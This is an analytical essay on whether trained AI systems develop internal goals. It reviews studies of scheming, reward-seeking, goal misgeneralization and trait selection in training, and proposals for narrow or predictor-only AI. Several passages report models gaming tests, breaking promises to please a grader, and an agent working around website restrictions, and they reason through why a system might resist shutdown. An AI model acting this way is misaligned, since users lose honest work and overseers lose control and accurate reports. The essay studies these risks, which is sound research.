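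A system is more likely to learn a fixed objective if its objective never changes during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might head for the red objects just as skillfully. Similarly, if every farm in training sold only tomatoes, a system might learn to produce tomatoes instead of filling orders, and nobody would notice until someone ordered a different crop. Training on many different requests encourages the system to pay attention to the request, though it could still learn to misread it in some consistent way.

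Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions that lead training to produce such optimizers were very poorly understood. They also assumed that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, though they said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Motives that work everywhere

A more recent argument concerns the motives that training strengthens, whether or not the network searches. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the principle that a pattern in an AI system gains influence if it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. In reinforcement learning, this mostly means behaviour that scores well. A motive, in the paper's sense, is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about some result. The result can be as modest as every opening bracket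 in a program having a closing one.

Suppose developers train the farm system on thousands of simulated farms, and that a program awards points for each order that the farm's records list as delivered. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could do equally well in such training:

- *Seeking the score.* The system finds boxes if that is the best way to get points. If it could get the same points more easily by marking unsent orders as delivered, it would do that.
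- *Scheming.* The system wants something long-term, such as a farm that expands for ever. It finds boxes because a poor score might lead the developers to change it before it has a chance to act on that aim.
- *A bundle of narrower motives.* The system tends to look for another supplier when one fails, to avoid waste and to warn customers about delays. Together these earn a high score, though none of them is an aim for the farm as a whole.

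Mallen and Shlegeris's main reason to doubt that bundles will win is that a bundle may contain no motive that fits a new situation, such as the first time the box supplier fails. If the system can still work out what would score well, training strengthens the general motive that led it to do so. They compare this with the way language models learn general patterns in text, which help with every passage, rather than memorizing each passage separately.

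Yet they think it highly plausible that a bundle will suffice, or nearly suffice, because developers may use only a handful of ways to compute rewards. This matters because the cybernetic argument is about the variety of disturbances, not the variety of rewards. The farm can go wrong in many ways even if the points always come from deliveries. A system would then need many skills, but a single motive concerned with deliveries could direct them all. That motive might well be internal if training never supplied any other goal, but it would still be narrow and close to what the owner wanted.

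Bundles also have the advantage of speed, because following a habit that fits the situation is quicker than working out which action serves a distant aim. And training stops long before it finds the best possible behaviour, so motives that score slightly less well can remain. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that much of current language models' behaviour still comes from the text they first learned from, even after reinforcement learning.

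*Physics of RL* models the argument about variety mathematically. On each attempt at a task, an AI system either reasons about how to earn reward or just applies its skill at that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment helps somewhat in others. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills, then adding environments makes this reasoning more likely to take over. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. In the simulations, this relation is close to a straight line on log-log axes.

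The conclusion depends heavily on those two conditions. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing for an agent that reasons about reward. It adds that even endless training needn't produce reward-seeking, because a system could in principle memorize a good action for every situation in training. The objection that bears most directly on step 4 came from a commenter, who pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in a great many environments but isn't a motive. Varied training favours whatever carries over, which on the farm could be estimating how many boxes a harvest will fill or judging whether a supplier is reliable.

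The experimental evidence is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that one OpenAI model sided more with its grader as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) didn't find the same effect in the open model Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that the subject still relies mainly on qualitative arguments, and offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common.

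Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise considers it far from certain that training will produce systems that seek high scores or something close to them. One reason is that developers can change the instructions they give in training so that a system that follows them also scores well. But *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, reports that current systems routinely write the expected answers to tests directly into their code or play down problems in their work. Though still somewhat incoherent, this behaviour increasingly resembles the pursuit of good scores. If so, the internal goal that training is most likely to produce comes from how people grade the work, and open environments don't require it.

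The selection argument also leaves out the effect of reflection and deliberation, which could matter more in very capable systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, describes this as the most important omission. A system with several motives might think about how they fit together and settle on a more unified aim. It might also decide to leave them as they are, as most people do, and the selection model gives no basis for predicting which is more likely.

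### Resourcefulness without a single planner

The arguments so far assume that one system does all the coping. The farm could instead use one program to detect when boxes are running low, another to list suppliers and a third to compare their prices and delivery dates, while the owner decides what to buy. Together they would deal with the bankruptcy, even though no program had the job of getting the orders out. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many such services. According to a summary of *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, his model suggests that advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction.

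Ashby's law allows this arrangement because it applies to the regulator as a whole and doesn't require every response to come from one component. Soares could reply that the farm, owner included, still returns to its target after each obstacle and therefore wants something in his sense. That is true, but the target is the owner's. There is still real pressure to let the farm act without its owner. If the bankruptcy notice arrives at two in the morning and the last available boxes go to whoever orders first, a farm that waits for its owner to wake up will lose them.

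### Subgoals for almost any task

Defenders of step 4 can reply that even a system with a short, supplied goal, such as a task that ends on Friday, will adopt subgoals, and that some of these are useful for nearly any task. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* gives knowledge, power and resources as examples of such "instrumentally convergent" goals. An open environment makes them more useful. If the farm system can't foresee what will go wrong, it can't prepare a specific remedy, but money, spare parts and a long list of contacts will help with most problems.

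Suppose each box supplier has a 10% chance of failing in a given week, independently of the others. With one supplier, the farm gets its boxes 90% of the time. A second raises this to 99%, a third to 99.9% and a fourth to 99.99%. If the system counts only whether the orders go out, it always has some reason to sign up another supplier. If it also counts each contract as a loss equal to one percentage point of success, it will stop at two, because the third adds only 0.9 of a point. Subgoals of this kind arise for almost any long task, but how far a system takes them depends on what else its goal includes.

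Persistence within a task is enough to give a system a reason to resist its owner, even if the task has a deadline. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the owner will switch the system off before Friday, and that the orders will then go unfilled. A system that counts only filled orders can raise its chance of filling them by up to two percentage points by preventing the shutdown, even if nothing after Friday counts toward its goal. The subgoal lapses when the task ends, but its effects may last longer. For example, the farm could be left with forty supply contracts, and a copy of the owner's bank password could remain on a server.

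This is the best argument for worrying about systems with supplied goals, and it doesn't assume that they have lasting aims. But it does assume that the system treats being switched off as a failure. If its goal is to meet the owner's current request, switching it off withdraws the request, so it gains nothing by preventing that. A separate desire to act with integrity could also outweigh a gain of two percentage points. The summary of *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* raises a related doubt, that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have.

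The prediction is firmer for systems that already have long-term aims of their own. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek long-term power because it is useful for almost any ultimate aim. But this argument starts from the lasting goal that step 4 was supposed to establish.

Training could turn a subgoal into a goal. *AI Goals Forecast* describes systems that come to pursue things that correlated with reward in training, even in new settings where those things no longer lead to it, and counts instrumentally convergent goals as a special case. Suppose the farm system trained on thousands of simulated weeks in which having spare cash let it rescue an order. It might keep hoarding cash even when the owner had asked it to spend the money on a new greenhouse. It would then have an internal goal that nobody gave it and that none of its tasks had required it to keep.

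## What experiments show about models and goals in trained AI systems

Researchers have looked inside trained networks for models and plans, and have changed what a system sees or believes to find out what it aims at. Most of these networks started without an explicit model, unlike the agents in Richens and colleagues' 20-state experiment, so they are a better test of whether training for success produces a model, as step 3 of the cybernetic argument requires.

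### Models and plans that nobody built in

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data contained only the names of squares, in the order they were played, and the model learned to predict legal next moves. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of the squares on the board, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

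A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited its internal activity to represent a different board. The model's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the edited board. It had learned how each move changes the board, which is a simple world model.

Planning requires more than keeping track of a board. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent trained with model-free reinforcement learning. This training uses rewards to make successful actions more likely, but the system has no separate component for predicting what actions will do.

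They worked in three steps:

1. They used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, such as the direction in which the agent will push a box.
2. They examined how the agent's internal representations of these concepts combined into a plan.
3. They edited the plans and confirmed that the agent's behaviour changed.

The plans appeared in training when the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. They resembled the result of a parallel search that works in both directions at once, for example forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. So training gave this agent something close to a search, not just stored answers like those in a chess endgame table. That makes Hubinger and colleagues' argument about learned search more plausible. But every Sokoban level has the same goal, so the result doesn't show where a more flexible system would get its goals.

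In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied agents in a more open environment called ForageWorld. Each agent has to explore, remember patches of food and survive in arenas that a program generates afresh. Agents with simple recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, developed structured ways of exploring, a memory for several features of each patch, and implicit planning. The researchers could detect these only with methods borrowed from neuroscience, because an ordinary score would have shown that the agents survived but not how.

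The arenas are only mildly open, since each new one combines familiar elements. Still, the results from them and from the Sokoban agent are evidence that planning can appear without an engineer building it in.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

A network can also predict events very well without learning what produces them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) showed this with planetary motion. It used an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained network extrapolates from a small amount of new information. If the network has learned Newton's mechanics, it should extrapolate in line with Newton's law after seeing a few examples of the forces on planets.

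The network predicted the planets' paths accurately, but its extrapolations about forces did not follow Newton's law. The researchers then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law those forces did follow. The resulting formula made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the network did not learn gravity even when trained on 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such data are divided.

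The follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, compares the difference to that between Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws. Kepler's ellipses describe where a planet will go next. Newton's laws also explain why, so they apply where there is no known ellipse to follow, such as when a spacecraft fires its engine for ten minutes. The paper attributes what a network learns to its inductive biases, the assumptions that its design and training favour before the data rule any out. More data of the same kind may therefore not be enough for a network to learn laws like Newton's.

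This result is compatible with the selection theorems, because the network only predicted the orbits of planets and never had to choose an action that would change one. Under Nayebi's theorem, a system needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test, and predicting undisturbed orbits doesn't test for forces. In Othello, by contrast, one misplaced disc can change which moves are legal, so a rough summary of the game soon leads to errors.

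For step 3, this means that a system needs a model only as detailed as its tasks require in order to succeed. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives a practical reason to want a more detailed one. Networks that did better on the probe also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same underlying model. The farm system might predict ordinary harvests perfectly from past harvests, then fail the first week the owner tries a new fertilizer.

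### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully but often went past it to the right-hand end of the level.

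The reward was always for getting the coin, but in training, reaching the right-hand end of the level earned the same points. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined the same kind of ambiguity in their example with red doors. The agents stayed competent in the new levels but did not pursue the coin, so competence can generalize without the intended goal.

A program generated the training levels with different layouts, obstacles and scenery, but this variety did not help the agents learn the right goal, because the coin never moved. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it.

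This separates two kinds of variety that the cybernetic argument treats as one. A greater variety of obstacles requires more skill, but variety affects which goal an agent learns only if it makes the possible goals conflict. If the farm system received only tomato orders in training, more pests and worse weather wouldn't teach it to fill other orders, but a few requests for basil might.

### Effort and consistency

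Unlike CoinRun agents, language models receive instructions. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) studied how fully these models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. This approach distinguishes a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it, which is not possible from ordinary test scores.

The researchers first measured each component skill separately. They used these measurements to estimate how well the model would do on a larger task if it used all its skills fully, then compared the estimate with its actual performance. In one set of tasks, the model had to build with blocks whose heights it could measure only imprecisely. A model may be able to average several measurements but still take only one before it starts to build.

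Most of the models performed worse than their skills allowed. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe today's systems. The method, which measures how fully a model uses its abilities separately from the abilities themselves, is still useful.

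*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't. It defines the model's incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the farm system handles the same box order many times and orders 40 boxes too many on average. If it alternates between 50 and 30 too many, the squared bias is 1,600 and the variance is 100, so incoherence is about 6%. If it alternates between 100 too many and 20 too few, the average error is the same but the variance is 3,600, and incoherence rises to 69%. The first pattern looks like a settled preference for spare boxes, while the second looks more like inconsistent behavior.

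Across the tasks and models that Hägele and colleagues tested, errors became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Greater capability didn't reliably reduce this incoherence, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

These findings count against the idea that today's models pursue one wrong goal more consistently as tasks get longer. They don't refute Soares, because his argument concerns systems that succeed at long tasks, while incoherence describes the cases in which systems fail. A system can also have a steady preference even when variance makes up a high share of its error. In the second pattern above, the farm system still orders 40 boxes too many on average.

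### Following the grader or the developer

If a system's internal goal and the goal it was given lead to the same action, observing its behaviour can't show which one it is pursuing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created a conflict between the two by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

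The method starts with two copies of the same model, each trained further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader is described as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Both copies then do the same task, and the difference in their behaviour shows whose preference has more influence.

Stating the preferences in a prompt would be easier, but a model might not believe them, or it might recognize a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues found examples of the second problem, including a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

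They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one coding environment, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest, but it can finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
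|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any invented documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. The early version became more honest after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets discuss honesty at length. The comparison between copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

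A second set of tests used harmless coding style choices, such as whether to write text in double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the model's tendency to side with one over the other stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Training had therefore mainly increased the grader's influence, rather than simply making the model more responsive to everything it believed.

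Reinforcing one kind of cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence for one possibility Mallen and Shlegeris describe, that a system seeks its score. The user's request doesn't mention the grader, yet the model shows the same concern with it in many tasks. But "do what the grader rewards" is an odd lasting goal, because what it requires in practice changes with the model's beliefs. The researchers could get a model that broke promises to keep them by changing what it thought would score well. In that respect the grader is like the dial on a thermostat, except that the user doesn't control it.

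The method also can't show why the grader matters to a model. The model might value a good score for its own sake or, like Mallen and Shlegeris's schemer, as protection for some other aim. Højmark and colleagues call the first kind of reward-seeking terminal and the second instrumental. Both lead to the same behaviour while someone is grading, but they could diverge once the graders lose their power over the model, because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to keep pleasing them.

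Reward-seeking also doesn't have to appear in everything a model does. A model might reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training, and rely on ordinary habits in conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

The effect may also depend on the model, since vigji didn't find it in Olmo 3 when comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This result shows that such training isn't enough by itself to produce the effect. Olmo and o3 had different starting points and different training, so we can't tell from the result which difference matters.

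### How training spreads a trait it doesn't reward

Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring what training favours, could help explain why one training run produces reward-seeking and another doesn't. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

The central idea is that training selects among a model's outputs, much as natural selection works on a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a separate derivation that shows how this works. A trait is any property of an output that we can score, such as whether the output mentions the grader. Let *s* be the score of one output and T the average over all the outputs the model might produce:

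$$T = \mathbb{E}[s]$$

A training update makes some outputs more likely and others less. Let ω be an output's new probability divided by its old one, so ω = 1.2 means that it has become 20% more likely. Because probabilities always add up to 1, the average of ω under the old probabilities is also 1. The new average score is 𝔼[ωs], so the change is

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

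The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to become more likely. In biology, this covariance is one term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. The second term accounts for changes in an output's trait score during the update. Such changes can happen when researchers measure a trait inside the network, but not when the trait is a property of the text itself, such as whether a sentence flatters the user.

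Suppose the farm system makes 100 attempts to deal with the box shortage, and in 25 of them it reasons about how the program awards points. An update then makes successful attempts 20% more likely and failed ones 20% less likely.

| Kind of attempt | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about points, succeeds | 20 | 24 |
| Reasons about points, fails | 5 | 4 |
| Doesn't reason about points, succeeds | 30 | 36 |
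| Doesn't reason about points, fails | 45 | 36 |

The share of attempts that include reasoning about points rises from 25% to 28%. It would rise by the same amount if this reasoning contributed nothing and merely occurred in attempts that succeeded for other reasons. Soubki and colleagues call this kind of spread hitchhiking. A trait that spreads during training may therefore be neither a goal nor a means to one.

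The first test of the idea used an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and a trait that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. The formula closely matched these changes.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The model was rewarded only for correct answers. To measure sycophancy, they changed one wrong hint to another and checked how often the model's answer followed. The changes the formula estimated were again close to those they measured directly.

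The formula accounts for a change once someone knows how the update altered each output's probability. It can't forecast the change, because calculating ω requires the updated model. A good match is therefore no evidence about what future training will produce. To forecast a change, researchers have to add assumptions about which outputs succeed, how quickly skills improve and what carries over between tasks.

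In the formula, the effect of an update depends on how often the model already reasoned about points. If only one attempt in a hundred had done so, with the same rates of success, an update of the same strength would have added about 0.16 percentage points instead of 3. If no attempts had, it would have added nothing. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* illustrates how a model's initial tendencies affect what reinforcement learning amplifies, and describes some of its results as "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

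### Why more varied training could favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues' framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose developers can make 1,200 updates and divide them equally among several environments. In each environment, a local habit starts with a 40% success rate and gains one percentage point per update there, up to 90%. Reasoning about the grader succeeds 70% of the time in every environment.

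| Environments | Updates in each | Final success of each local habit | How long reasoning about the grader is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 90% | The first 30 updates |
| 10 | 120 | 90% | The first 300 updates |
| 100 | 12 | 52% | All 1,200 updates |

When a model trains in one environment, a habit specific to that environment soon works better than reasoning about the grader, and training then favours the habit. No habit gets enough practice to become the better strategy when training covers a hundred environments. If reasoning about the grader in one environment makes the model more likely to do so in the others, every update strengthens that reasoning.

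This result depends on computing power being fixed. If the developers had given each of the hundred environments its own 1,200 updates, every local habit would have reached 90%, and reasoning about the grader would have been ahead for only the first 3,000 of 120,000 updates. The pressure comes from having many environments relative to the amount of practice in each. Adding both environments and computing power could therefore increase the pressure, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

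In the terms of *Physics of RL*, the example starts with a "skill gap" of 30 percentage points in favour of reasoning about the grader. According to the post, this reasoning can also start out behind local skills and come to dominate if it improves faster than they do. But one commenter pointed out that thinking about the grader may be useless without the local skill. A system that knows it will earn points for finding boxes still has to find them, and it might be more effective to train that skill directly.

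*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could settle some of these questions. Researchers would make a language model reason about reward more often, train it on single environments and then on groups of them, and measure how far each skill carries over.

The prediction is consistent with the CoinRun result, in which variety led agents towards the intended goal. Moving the coin creates levels in which running to the right fails, so training can penalize that behaviour. No new environment can penalize a competent reward-seeker in this way, because it pursues the reward itself. As Højmark and colleagues argue, a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader can score as well as a model that does what its developers intend, so widening the range of training tasks may not remove it. A different grader could remove it, but only if that grader could detect the cases in which the rewarded behaviour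 isn't what the developers want.

Even if the prediction holds, it supports step 4 only when practice is limited and the two conditions in *Physics of RL*, an average advantage and easy transfer, are met. An open environment does not guarantee any of these three conditions.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because nobody sets up the conflict in advance. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

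This is the kind of persistence Soares describes, except that the obstacle is a restriction rather than a bankrupt supplier. At least three explanations fit the reports. The system may have cared only about completing the task someone had just given it. It may have learned a habit of persisting whatever the task. Or it may have been pursuing an aim of its own, such as a high score, that the restriction threatened.

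*TAP* (2026) shows how training could produce a habit of acting without checking first. It studies agents in tasks where acting immediately is usually safe but does harm in roughly one episode in ten. An agent can avoid nearly all the harm by checking first, which takes extra steps. On all three benchmarks, agents earned more on average in episodes where they acted without checking than in those where they checked, even though all the harmful episodes were ones where they hadn't checked.

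Suppose the farm system always earns 8 points for checking first, while acting at once earns 10 points on nine days out of ten and 0 on the other, when it causes damage. Acting at once averages 9 points, so training on the average score favours it. *TAP* reports that untrained agents checked first in some episodes, and that they did so less as training went on. In terms of the Price equation, checking covaried negatively with reinforcement.

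An agent with this history would tend to keep going in any task, even without a lasting aim. Working around a restriction is weak evidence for an internal goal, because ordinary training on average reward can account for it. Claude could still be a reward-seeker, since a reward-seeker that had learned that direct action scores well would behave the same way.

### Which findings separate supplied goals from internal ones

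An experiment can separate the two kinds of goal only if they lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues come closest to doing this, with cases where the grader's preference conflicts with those of the users or developers. A system that only pursues supplied goals should follow the person it is working for in these cases, but the late version of o3 often didn't. This shows that o3 had a target that wasn't in the request. It remains unclear whether that target is the system's final aim or a means to something else.

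In CoinRun, two possible goals conflict, but the agent receives neither as an input. The experiment shows that training can fix a target inside an agent and that the target can be the wrong one. It can't show whether an agent that had learned to follow instructions would keep such a target after someone gave it a new one. The Sokoban experiment has the same limitation, and the Othello and planetary networks were predictors with no task to pursue.

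Everitt and colleagues' scores and Hägele and colleagues' measure of incoherence reflect how well and how steadily a system pursues what someone asked for. A low score could come from a competing internal goal or from carelessness, and the two would look the same. The counts of traits are similarly ambiguous, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* accepts this, since its account of motivations makes no claim about the mechanism behind them.

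None of these studies tests the cases that matter most for step 5, in which the owner cancels a task halfway or replaces it with another. An experiment could give an agent a long task, let it overcome several obstacles, and then withdraw the request at a point where continuing would still earn a good score. If the agent stopped, it would show that it can persist at a task and still take its goals from someone else. If it kept going, and did the same across many unrelated tasks, that would be much better evidence of an internal goal than overcoming any number of obstacles.

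## Can AI be kept narrow or tool-like?

The theorems leave room for capable AI that stays narrow or lets people make the decisions. Several researchers have proposed ways to build it, each removing a different condition of the cybernetic argument, such as the open domain, the long task or the internal goal. Some critics reply that a system restricted in this way couldn't do the work, a claim of impossibility that only a theorem could establish. Others reply that it could, but that its users would lose out to people using less restricted systems. Whether that is true depends on costs, speeds and laws.

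### Closing the domain

A controller in a closed domain needs few responses because few disturbances reach it. Fences and platform doors protect Landgrebe and Smith's airport train from almost everything a self-driving car has to handle, so the train needs little more than a timetable, a speed control and a brake.

The farm's owner could close off a greenhouse in a similar way, with fine netting, double doors and a single variety of tomato, so that a small program could run it. But people would have to mend the netting, check new plants for pests and turn away orders for basil. If whitefly got in anyway, the program could not respond. Closing a domain therefore shifts some of the regulation from the AI system to people. It also rules out jobs that are open by nature, such as finding boxes when a supplier goes bankrupt.

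In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that narrow systems might be enough for much of science, since most investigations stay within one field. For problems that need more creativity, they propose deriving a narrow system from a powerful general one, so that it inherits some of the general system's skill but knows only about its own field. Someone would still have to build the general system and keep it safe. They accept that narrowness doesn't entirely eliminate the risks of agency.

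A more flexible version of the idea allows some systems to be general. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to avoid that combination and build tools that lack at least one of the three. For example, an irrigation robot could run unattended all summer because it only irrigates. A general assistant could advise on every part of the farm if the owner approved each action.

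Aguirre doesn't expect developers to hold back voluntarily. He wants governments to track and cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, partly through security features in the chips. He thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from liability. Regulators would also demand stronger evidence of safety for more capable systems.

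A cap on the computing power used to train models does little to limit autonomy, because people can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent without training it further. A cap on the computing power used to run models helps more, since an agent that works all day uses more than an assistant that answers ten questions. Strict liability could also deter people from turning models into agents, provided that courts can find those responsible.

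In March 2025, Aguirre thought AI still lagged in autonomy, though companies were putting vast resources into it. By late 2026, agents were acting on live websites, as Anthropic's report on Claude shows, so developers have moved towards the combination he wanted them to avoid. He claims that companies and countries in a race won't stop at tools unless governments make them, not that powerful tools are impossible. He says the political and social will is missing.

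### Shortening the horizon

Bengio and colleagues also suggest limiting how far ahead a system can plan, so that it can't devise complex and dangerous plans. The most extreme version is a myopic agent, which looks only one step ahead and doesn't need a world model. But such a system neglects later benefits. If spraying the tomatoes costs €40 today and saves €300 worth of fruit in three weeks, a system that counts only today's money won't spray.

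The owner could fix this by scoring each day's situation according to the harvest it is likely to lead to. Spraying then comes out €260 ahead, so the system sprays. It still looks only one step ahead, but it acts as if it had planned for three weeks because the score already reflects those weeks.

Chaining short steps together also produces a system with a long horizon. One program could break "fill this week's orders" into a list of small goals, and a myopic system could achieve them one at a time. By Richens and colleagues' theorem, if the two together succeeded at a wide enough range of long goals, they would have to contain a world model. Any part of that model missing from the myopic system would have to be in the program that writes the list.

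*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* suggests a related restriction, on AI that can change its own behaviour without a person in the training process. An open-loop system carries out its plan regardless of the results, while a closed-loop system adjusts to them. If an open-loop paperclip machine makes too few paperclips, it will keep doing so until a person improves it, which gives that person a chance to decide whether to. The post acknowledges that anyone can make a closed-loop system by combining two open-loop ones, and offers a guess that the restriction would make us perhaps 20% safer.

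A strict ban on feedback would rule out many useful systems, including thermostats. One commenter pointed out that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the 1990s, and that self-driving cars rely on it too. Engineers limit how far and how fast such systems can change each setting. The same approach could work for a chain of short steps, with a limit on how much each step can spend or alter. Wang and colleagues describe agents that already work through thousands of steps, so short horizons are now more realistic for parts of a system than for the whole.

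### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The theorems allow it to have an excellent world model and no goals. But training could still give it a goal. For example, if training rewarded the accuracy of its predictions over the long run, a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues designed their proposal, Scientist AI, to avoid this. They describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act in the world). In their view, a system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities.

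Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea into a formal safety argument. Their design has three stages:

1. *Sorting the data.* Most texts become records of who claimed what. If a brochure says that a spray kills whitefly, the record is "the seller wrote that this spray kills whitefly". Whether the spray works is a separate fact that nobody has observed.
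2. *Predicting.* A network learns to estimate the probability of such facts, given all the data. For hard questions, it can generate possible explanations and average over them.
3. *Releasing the answer.* A guardrail estimates how much an answer would raise the risk of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The most important rule, which the paper calls consequence-invariance, is that developers must not reward or select a predictor during training for what happens when people use its answers. Suppose the predictor says that basil won't sell, so the owner doesn't advertise it, and it doesn't sell. Rewarding the predictor for this would encourage forecasts that make themselves come true. Under the rule, the poor sales can become data for a later predictor but can't count in favour of this one.

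Some questions have more than one accurate answer because the answer affects the outcome. Suppose a garden centre stocks basil only if the predictor gives it at least a 50% chance of selling well. Answers of 80% and 5% could both be accurate once the garden centre acted on them, and a hidden preference could determine which one the predictor gave. The 2025 paper suggests asking what the probability would be if the answer had no effect on the world. In the 2026 design, separate code chooses between such answers using explicit rules that people can audit.

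The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

To define R, the paper groups the possible predictors by their training error before training begins. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

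Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. If a disaster required 50 false assurances of safety, each with an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all 50 would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But mistakes often have a common cause, and a single wrong belief about a chemical could produce all 50 false assurances. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be less rare if training hardly penalizes the errors that make them dangerous.

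The theorem also assumes that C is small. Consequence-invariance makes this plausible, though not certain, because nothing in training directly rewards a predictor for being dangerous. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper sets out requirements for the first stage, sorting the data, but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

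### Choosing what to investigate

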